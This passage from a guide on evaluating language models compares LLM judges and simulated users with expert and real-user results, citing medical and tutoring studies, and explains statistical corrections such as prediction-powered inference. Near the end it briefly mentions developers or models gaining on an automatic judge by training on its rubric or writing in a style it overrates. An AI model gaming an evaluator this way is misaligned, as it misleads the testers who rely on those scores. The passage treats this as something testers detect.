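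Bokov and colleagues also cite a study of real cases by Shi and colleagues, in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. By contrast, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of several models matched the ratings of expert panels better than a second human panel did. The jury's correlation with the experts was 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for safety, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for the second panel. But the second panel rated only 30 cases, so its figures are imprecise.

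Using a jury made less difference in the Rwandan study. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave marks equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the 11 criteria. A jury with carefully chosen weights did so on five, and one that counted every judge equally did so on only one. The judges agreed with one another far more than with the clinicians, so a jury mostly repeated their shared errors. Nearly all of them gave perfect marks for freedom from demographic bias to all of about 3,000 answers, including some in which local clinicians had seen a problem.

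Marking one answer cost $9.17 with clinicians and about 12 cents with Claude. Having Claude mark only the four criteria it handles well would lose most of that saving, because clinicians would still have to read every answer to mark the other seven.

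## Simulated users and what changes with real ones

An automatic judge can grade a conversation, but someone still has to have that conversation with the model, and an arena like Google's needs hundreds of new conversations for every new model. A simulated user can supply the user's side for little more than the cost of running the models.

### How a simulated user works

The tester gives the simulated user a case file, a persona and rules on what to reveal. In the fraction example, the case file could record the pupil's mistake. The persona could be a ten-year-old who types short answers and gets bored easily. The rules could have her explain her method only if the tutor asks how she got 2/5, and accept that she was wrong only after comparing 2/5 with 1/2.

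Testers can vary these parts systematically. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models prepare patients to leave hospital, has 320 patient cases, 20 in each of 16 disease groups. Each group has the same mix of personalities and levels of health literacy, so a tester can see whether a model explains things well only to patients who know some medicine.

The rules are hard to enforce because language models make things up. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, split each patient's record into single facts, such as "headaches" and "two weeks", and told the simulated patient to answer from these. If an answer contradicted the record, a program discarded it and reminded the simulated patient of the relevant fact. The rate of invented facts was 12.9% with a plain prompt, 7.6% with the list of facts, and 4.9% with both the list and the reminders.

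It is also hard to make simulated users write and behave like real people. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental health chatbots, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the simulated users to leave if they thought the conversation would no longer help them, and many did, apparently in frustration.

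A tester can store these instructions and use them again next year. A new tutor may ask different questions, but the simulated pupil will answer using the same facts, persona and rules. The pupil's wording still varies from run to run, so each case needs several conversations. The tester also has to keep the same language model as the pupil, which is easiest with an open-weight model.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

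Repeatable conversations are useful only if simulated users behave enough like real ones. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine*. They tested whether people make better health decisions with a chatbot's help.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. They revised each one until all three agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

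The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. This produced 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model.

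| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

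Participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were significantly less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, but the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

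One missing detail could change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, though a good doctor would have asked how the headache began.

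Models also made mistakes largely unrelated to missing symptoms. Two of the 30 conversations went wrong because the model focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In another, the model gave someone in the UK part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

More information was lost after the model replied. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants put one in their final answer. So in at least half of the conversations that ended without a relevant condition, the model had already named one.

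Participants had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong conditions, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more when they answered alone. The gap was smaller for the level of care, where each answer had to be one of five options.

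### Comparing exams and simulated patients with real people

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. Across the ten scenarios, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly. Some exam scores are imprecise because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain.

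For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. Its prompt contained the whole scenario and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It held ten conversations with each model about each scenario, or 300 in all.

The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much closer to the models' 56.3% average when working alone than to the real participants' 43% overall. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. If each person had a 43% chance of being right, ten people would all be right or all wrong less than 1% of the time.

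The researchers measured the link between simulated and real results with regression slopes, not correlations. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did 3.3 points better on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so real people did not do better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better.

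The slopes for the level of care are weaker evidence against simulated patients than they seem. If real people succeeded 30% of the time in every scenario where simulated patients scored 0%, and 60% of the time in every scenario where simulated patients scored 100%, the slope would be only 0.3. The simulated patients would still have separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. This doesn't explain the slopes near zero for naming conditions, where real people's success barely changed with the simulated patients' scores.

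These comparisons show how well each test predicts which *scenarios* people find hard. A buyer wants to know which *model* will serve people best, but the trial provides little evidence on that because it included only three models and people did similarly with all of them. It also tested only one simulated patient, with a fairly simple prompt, and a better-designed one might have predicted those difficulties more accurately.

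### Older models and acted symptoms

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three models they tested. They agree that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether real users will benefit.

The participants relayed symptoms from a written case instead of their own and were paid £2.25, so some may have made less effort than a worried patient would. A real patient can also answer questions that the written case doesn't cover, such as whether pressing on the sore spot makes it worse. But participants had all the relevant facts in front of them in clear English, which real patients don't have.

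The trial scored answers against the doctors' key and did not ask experts to rate the conversations, so it can't show whether a model explained things clearly or asked sensible questions. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) partly addressed this gap. Two raters, who didn't know which model they were reading, judged the longest conversations from two of the scenarios, using an instrument designed to assess how doctors deal with patients. The raters disagreed even on basic points, such as whether a model's failure to reply was a technical fault or a sign of hostility.

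### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so it isn't known whether the gap has narrowed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relied on the original figures.

Two other trials may help answer the question. A Chinese trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration* finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. According to Veeva's listing, it compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, but the results don't seem to be public yet. Researchers in Lahore are testing a possible remedy, a structured chatbot intended to deal with incomplete accounts of symptoms. Their trial, described in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, compares it with a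 standard chatbot.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a clinic study in which the physicians watching never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients were better off with the chatbot.

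Newer models still seem to have trouble when information is missing. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models assess reports of safety incidents in healthcare. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached accurate verdicts, but behaved inconsistently when they had to interact to reach one. Test format also still affects scores. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five leading models judged how urgently patients needed care, averaging 63.6% accuracy in one format and 70.1% in another. The gap with real users could well be smaller than in 2024, but it is unlikely to have disappeared.

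### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

The medical trial could not show much about ranking models, but *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study from Microsoft Research, gives some evidence. The study used 396 questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Online workers answered them with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Workers had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. They earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others had to try each question alone first.

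The researchers also tested the models alone in two formats. In the usual benchmark format, the model could reply only with a letter. In the free-text format, they pasted in the question and its options, let the model answer as it liked, and had GPT-4o extract the answer. On average, letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points, and free-text scores differed by 10. A tester can therefore make a multiple-choice benchmark considerably more realistic by letting the model write normally.

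The difference between the models was smaller when people used them. In the free-text format of the benchmark, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. People who went straight to the chatbot were 9 points more accurate with GPT-4o than with Llama, and those who tried the question first were only 5 points more accurate. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, but a school using it to decide whether GPT-4o was worth a higher price would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

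The difference shrank partly because people lowered GPT-4o's accuracy and sometimes raised Llama's. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, because they could catch some of its many mistakes. People generally benefited from the help, unlike in the medical trial. Those who first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a chatbot and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

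Working alone, a model answered some questions correctly in all 50 attempts, but people using it still got some of these wrong. In more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o where this happened, the model gave the right answer in only 36%, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of these conversations, the person had not copied the question closely, and often asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

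In these conversations, the trouble usually began before the model answered, but in the medical trial at least half of the failures came after the model had named a relevant condition. The difference may come from the tasks, since a mathematics question has one answer that is easy to copy, while a patient has to choose among several possible illnesses. A tester should record both what the model told the user and what the user did with it.

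### Training a simulated user to make mistakes

To build a better simulated user, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on what real people had typed in conversations about 237 of the questions, including their final answers. They tested it on the other 159 questions, with ten simulated conversations for each question and model. The table shows how well each method predicted real people's accuracy on these 159 questions.

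| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 points | 40 points |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulated user, prompt only | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulated user, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Fine-tuning improved the simulated user, mainly because the original version couldn't reproduce human mistakes and so made the models look too good. Before fine-tuning, the simulated user's results correlated less with real results than those from free text, which means pasting the question into the model without any simulation. After fine-tuning, its correlation for Llama was only 0.04 higher than that of free text.

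The researchers tested the simulated user on new questions, but only with the two models that appeared in its training data. Someone evaluating a newer model needs to know whether the simulated user also works with models that were not in that data. For example, people may write differently to a chatbot that asks more questions, and a simulated user trained on older conversations would not have learned to do the same.

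### Benchmarks for tutoring and consultations

Some tutoring benchmarks avoid simulating a pupil by stopping the conversation at a fixed point. In *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a model receives the start of a mathematics tutoring session and writes the teacher's next message. Every model sees the same conversation, so the test is easy to repeat. Human teachers led the sessions, but in one of the two main sources they were teaching simulated pupils.

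A small scoring model compares each reply with the one the teacher wrote. The researchers tested it on 482 replies by novice teachers that expert teachers had rewritten. It preferred the expert's version 84% of the time, while general-purpose models prompted to act as judges did so less than 70% of the time. This is good evidence that it can distinguish giving a hint from giving away the answer. But it also preferred replies from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to the teachers' replies 64% of the time, the same rate as for Google's LearnLM, so it may favor replies that only look like good teaching. In longer conversations, Llama's rate fell to 45%, while LearnLM's was 66%.

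Even the longer conversations end with a single reply from the model, which can hide problems that build up over several replies. In Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues' *SafeTutors* (2026), the average rate of teaching failures was 17.7% when a scripted pupil sent one message and 77.8% when the pupil kept steering the tutor towards bad teaching over several messages.

*MedDialogRubrics* tests whole consultations. A model plays the doctor and questions a simulated patient for up to 12 turns, and automatic judges check whether the model asked the questions that matter for the case. Language models drafted more than 60,000 criteria, and a panel of three experts kept those that at least two members approved. Gong and colleagues checked the judges against experts on 300 cases and found good agreement, with F1 scores of 75% to 79% for the majority vote of three judges. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro,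 covered only about 52% of the experts' points.

The simulated patients received perfect scores for human-like language, thinking and behaviour, and 99.2% for relevance, but they were not compared with real patients. Patients who almost always give relevant answers are useful for testing whether a model asks the right questions, but not for testing how it handles someone who rambles or forgets.

The ranking could also depend on how many questions a patient is willing to answer. After four turns, GPT-5 had covered less than DeepSeek-R1, but by the ninth it was ahead. If real patients tend to give up after four questions, a test with simulated patients who never give up could favour the wrong model.

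Many developers check only whether a simulated user seems convincing. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), which simulates people who believe health misinformation, annotators rated how well each simulated user kept to its assigned beliefs and health literacy. In *VeriSim* (2026), evaluators gave simulated patients an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. These checks can catch obvious faults, but each conversation can look realistic even if the simulated users are far more alike than real people. *PSI-Bench* (2026) uses a better standard, comparing simulated depression patients to 1,398 human conversations. But about two-thirds of those conversations came from paid online workers seeking emotional support, so they are an imperfect guide to patients in a clinic.

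### How to test a simulated user

The tester first needs conversations between real people and several models, on the same tasks the simulated user will perform. These can be cheap to collect if the people don't have to be experts. Bean and colleagues paid participants about £2,900 in total, or £730 for each group of 600 responses, not counting the doctors' time or the recruitment website's fees. Children and seriously ill patients are much harder to recruit, so simulating them is more useful.

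If the simulated user will learn from these conversations, the tester should set aside some tasks and at least one model for the final check. The tester then runs the simulated user on the same tasks, with as many conversations per task as there were real ones, and compares the spread of results. For a task on which a share *p* of users succeed:

spread = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The variance in success among users attempting the same task is 0.25 when half of them succeed and 0 when all succeed or all fail. If it is near 0 for simulated users but near 0.25 for real ones, the simulated users are too uniform, even if their average success rate across tasks is right. The tester should also compare the two groups on how long their messages are, how many they send and how often they give up.

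Next, the tester compares what users leave out. Someone lists the facts that matter in each case, such as the sudden start of the headache, and an automatic judge or a person marks which ones appear in the first message and which appear later. The two groups should omit the same facts about equally often. This comparison needs more than the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely in the medical trial. A rate of 53% measured from 30 conversations has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and with 100 conversations it would be about 10. The tester should also compare how often users receive the right answer and then ignore it.

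The last comparison is between the models' results with simulated users and their results with real ones. It covers both the order of the models and the sizes of the gaps between them. It needs more than a few models, because chance alone would put three in the right order one time in six. It also needs a simple baseline, such as giving each model the task directly, without a user. If the baseline predicts the results with real users as well as the simulated user does, as it nearly did for Llama in *ChatBench*, the tester can save the expense of a simulated user.

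As with expert ratings, chance variation limits how closely simulated results can be expected to match real ones. The tester can estimate that limit by splitting the real users into two random halves and comparing their results. A simulated user is good enough for a task if it predicts real users' results about as well as another group of real people would. The tester has to repeat the check for a different group of users, since a simulated user that behaves like adults doing online surveys may behave nothing like a ten-year-old stuck on fractions.

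## Combining a small expert sample with automated scores

An automatic judge can save experts some time even if its marks don't always match theirs. If experts rate a random sample of the answers the judge has marked, a tester can measure how far its marks are off on average and correct for the error. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI) (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). Survey researchers had long used the same idea to get more precise estimates from small samples.

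### Correcting the judge's average

The basic formula is:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert − judge) on the small set

Suppose a hospital has 2,100 answers from a chatbot. Physicians rate a random sample of 100 as acceptable or not, and an automated judge rates all 2,100. The judge passes 80% of the 2,000 answers that the physicians didn't rate. In the sample of 100, the judge passes 82 and the physicians pass 70, so its pass rate is 12 points higher than theirs. Subtracting those 12 points from 80% gives an estimate that physicians would pass 68% of the chatbot's answers.

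The margin of error depends on how much the differences between expert and judge vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(V(expert − judge) / *n* + V(judge) / *N*)

Here *n* is the number of answers in the small set, *N* is the number in the large set, and V is the variance. If the judge and the physicians disagree on 16 of the 100 answers, the margin is 7.7 points, compared with 9.0 for the physicians' ratings alone.

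The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. If the judge scores answers 12 points too high on average, its average on the large set will be 12 points too high. In a random sample, the physicians' ratings will average 12 points below the judge's, apart from chance, so adding this difference of −12 corrects the error. This works only if the sample is random. If the physicians had rated only the easiest answers, the difference would reflect the judge's error on easy answers, which may be smaller. The judge also must not have been trained on the same 100 ratings, because it would then match them better than it matches the rest. A tester who trains a judge on expert ratings therefore needs new ratings for the correction.

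Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems and calculated 95% intervals for the difference between each pair. Without the correction, intervals based only on one automatic judge's scores were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

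### How many ratings a judge saves

The same estimate can be written another way:

estimate = experts' average + *λ* × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

In the hospital example, the judge passed 82% of the sample but 80% of the rest, so it is likely that the sample was slightly easier than the rest and that the physicians' 70% is slightly too high. The weight *λ* sets how much to adjust for this. A weight of 1 gives the earlier 68%, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.68, which gives 68.6% with a margin of 7.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to estimate the best weight from the data.

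When the automated set is very large and its scores are weighted optimally, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *r*² times its value with the expert sample alone, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores for individual answers.

| Correlation | 100 expert ratings do the work of | Expert ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 49% |
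| 0.9 | 526 | 81% |

An automated judge can have a high agreement rate with experts but a weak correlation, because some agreement happens by chance. If all of it does, the judge's scores don't reduce the number of expert ratings needed. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on HealthBench implies a correlation of about 0.42 for single marks, so combining 100 physician marks with GPT-4.1's would give about the same precision as 121 physician marks alone. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) reports a somewhat larger gain with GPT-4, which increased the effective size of human-labelled samples by up to 50% in the paper's experiments.

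The automated score can be any score available for every task, including a simulated user's result, and not only one from a judge that reads the same conversation as the experts. In *ChatBench*, the fine-tuned simulated user's accuracy with GPT-4o correlated at 0.63 with real people's accuracy across questions. Combining its scores with results from real people on 100 questions would give about the same precision as trying 166 questions with real people alone, given the same number of people per question. In the medical trial, simulated patients would have done almost nothing to reduce the number of real people needed to test how well patients name conditions, because their results barely tracked real people's.

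To compare two models, a tester needs the correlation between the difference in the experts' scores for the two models and the difference in the judge's scores. A judge that can tell easy tasks from hard ones may still be poor at identifying which model did better on a given task. Testing both models on the same tasks also helps. In the translation data, using different tasks for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

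With few expert ratings, estimating the weight can add more error than the judge removes. *No Free Lunch* (2025) challenges the claim that PPI++ never does worse than ignoring the judge. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* proposes a method designed to be at least as efficient as using real data alone, even in small samples. More simply, the tester can fix the weight in advance, perhaps from last year's ratings, since any weight chosen without looking at the new ratings leaves the estimate unbiased. The tester should also fix the number of ratings in advance, and not keep adding them until one model is clearly ahead, because the usual interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

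### Why the saving is often less than half

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of expert ratings needed by more than half.

For example, suppose experts accept 90 of a model's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 90. At best, the judge rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' is then 0.44, and combining 100 expert ratings with the judge's scores gives an estimate about as precise as 180 expert ratings alone. At worst, the judge accepts everything, which still matches the experts on 90 answers but provides no information about which ones are bad.

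The proof applies to yes-or-no marks and random samples of expert ratings. It assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are acceptable. Under those conditions, no unbiased method can more than double the value of the expert ratings, however many answers the judge marks. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI, but not for every method.

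The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI is fourfold instead of twofold. This could well apply to tutoring, since noticing that a tutor has given away the answer is much easier than teaching well. Rubrics and reference answers can also make judging easier. The twofold limit is much more likely to apply when a judge assesses a difficult diagnosis without either. Cheap, weak models are also easier to judge. In the researchers' tests on MMLU with yes-or-no marks, the best possible saving exceeded twofold only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

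### Choosing which answers experts rate

A tester can also use the judge's scores to decide which answers experts should see. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sorted answers into ten bins by judge score, sampled from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human ratings, weighting each bin by its size.

They tried this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems that cite evidence. With the same number of ratings, simple random sampling gave squared errors 7% to 62% higher than their method did on the preference data. For one question-answering system, the error was nearly three times as high. This gain exceeds the twofold limit, probably because checking whether a source supports an answer is easier than finding the answer.

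After the researchers had sorted answers into bins, even the best possible weighted correction reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. The bins and the correction use largely the same information, so most testers who use bins can skip the correction. Fewer bins work better when there are few ratings. On one dataset with four types of task and 100 ratings, five bins per type worked better than ten, which left most bins with only two ratings.

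The weights matter most when experts rate disproportionately many answers from some bins. Suppose a judge passes 1,600 of 2,000 answers and fails 400, and experts rate 50 from each group. They accept 41 of the answers the judge passed and 8 of those it failed. The unweighted acceptance rate is 49%, but the judge passed four-fifths of the answers, so the correct estimate is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 16%, or about 69%.

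In principle, experts should rate more answers from bins where their verdicts vary most, but nobody knows which bins those are before the experts have rated anything. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's own uncertainty as a guide, the change in squared error for the 19 systems ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top bin as almost certainly good, so the number of human ratings for that bin fell from 25 to 5, even though 23% of the answers in that bin lacked support from their cited evidence. It is therefore safer to start by sampling in proportion to bin size.

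A hospital may still want physicians to read every answer that a judge flags as dangerous. Szymanski and colleagues likewise note that automatic scores can show early on that a team needs experts. Physicians' ratings of the flagged answers help find faults, but the tester should leave these extra ratings out of the average, or the model will look worse than it is.

### Testing twenty models in stages

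Prediction-powered inference (PPI) saves little when new conversations are expensive to collect, as in a tutoring arena, because the automated judge needs many conversations to score. A tester with many models can save more by dropping most of the models before collecting the conversations.

Suppose a group of schools wants to choose among 20 language models for tutoring. It gives all 20 a multiple-choice exam, uses an automatic judge to score the best eight against an existing rubric, and has experts compare the best three head to head. To check the judge, experts also rate 50 answers from each of the eight models, spending five minutes on each answer.

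| Stage | Models | Expert hours | Fees for running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | 20 | 0 | up to $1,200 |
| Rubric with automatic judge | 8 | 33 | up to $2,400 |
| Expert match-ups, all three pairings | 3 | 2,280 | up to $1,000 |

*Estimates use the costs given earlier: up to $61 for an exam run, up to $300 for a rubric run, and 760 paid hours for each pairing.*

The staged plan takes about 2,300 expert hours, or £82,000 at £35.29 an hour. Comparing all 20 tutors with one common opponent would take 14,440 hours and cost about £510,000. Nearly all the staged plan's money goes on the final comparison, so letting an extra model through the exam adds only about four expert hours and a few hundred dollars.

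The exam might eliminate the tutor that experts would have liked best. The table shows how likely that tutor is to remain after this first round.

| Correlation between exam and expert ratings | Top 5 go through | Top 8 go through | Top 10 go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 63% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 78% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 95% | 98% |

*Estimates for 20 models, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.*

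If exam scores correlate with expert ratings at 0.5 and eight tutors go through, the exam eliminates the best tutor more than one time in five. If the rubric stage then keeps it 80% of the time, the best tutor has about a 62% chance of reaching the final. A correlation of 0.5 is quite plausible for a shortlist of similar models, even if the exam predicts expert ratings much better across a wide range of models. The loss may be small, though, if another finalist is nearly as good.

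One remedy is to let a few rejected models through at random. If the group adds two of the 12 rejected tutors to the eight that passed, the best tutor's chance of getting through rises from 78% to about 82%. Taking the top ten instead would raise it to 85%, so random picks are a less effective way to keep a good model.

The main reason to include randomly chosen rejects is to check whether the exam selects better tutors. Without them, the group would not know how rejected tutors would have done in the later stages. If they do as well on the rubric and in the experts' 50 ratings as the tutors that passed, the exam is not selecting better tutors. Two models are too few to judge by, but a group that repeats the test four times a year would have eight. When calculating the correlation between the exam and later stages, the group should count each random pick six times, because each represents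 six of the 12 rejects.

The rubric stage has a similar weakness. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of answers from the judge's preference for a style of presentation. More comparisons therefore won't show whether the top three models are the best tutors or just write in the style the judge prefers. The paper proposes testing for this with a few trusted labels for each judge and task, and the experts' ratings of the eight models can serve as those labels.

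In the final, the group may want to send more experts to whichever pair is closest. Most versions of PPI assume the tester chose the pairs without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version that remains valid when earlier results guide the choice. With only three finalists, fixing the number of match-ups for each pair in advance is simpler.

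### When to repeat the check

A judge that worked for last year's models may fail on better ones. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On those 20, the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some others. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking still changed a lot.

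A tester should collect new expert ratings for each generation of models instead of reusing the old correction. Suppose an automated judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of last year's answers were good, the judge passed 60% of them, so the correction was −10 points. If 80% of this year's answers are good, the judge passes 78%. The old correction would lower that to 68%, 12 points below the true figure.

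Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this error by correcting for the two pass rates separately:

true share of good answers = (judge's pass rate − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

For the new model, this gives (78 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 80%, which is correct. In one of their examples, with the same two pass rates, a tester needs about 200 expert-rated answers to get an interval less than ten points wide. The correction works for a new model only if the judge still passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, so the judge could pass more of its bad answers.

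Changing a prompt is also a reason to repeat the check, as is an update to the judge's underlying model. A new instruction can make the judge stricter, or it can make the tutor's answers longer, which some judges reward.

Training on the rubric is harder to notice because developers may not disclose it. The warning sign is that a model's scores from the judge rise much more than its ratings from experts. If the judge scored 12 points too high last year and scores 20 points too high now, a tester would need about 360 expert ratings in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. This assumes that the differences between the judge's and experts' scores vary as much as in the hospital example.

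Using new questions removes some of the benefit of training on old ones. Ding and colleagues redraw the test questions for MedBench about every three months, sampling across tasks and specialties, and keep the answers on their own server. A tester could have experts rate a random sample from each new set. But new questions don't help if a model has learned to write in a style that the judge overrates, so the tester still has to compare the judge's marks with the experts'.

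Combining expert ratings with automated scores for new models requires experts who are still available. *EuroExec* warns that adding newer models to an expert study becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the study's participants. It is worth booking the same experts for a few hours every quarter from the start. At five minutes per answer, one expert can rate 50 answers from a new model in about four hours. Those ratings would measure the automated judge's error to within about 11 points, which is enough to reveal a serious problem and show whether a larger sample is needed.
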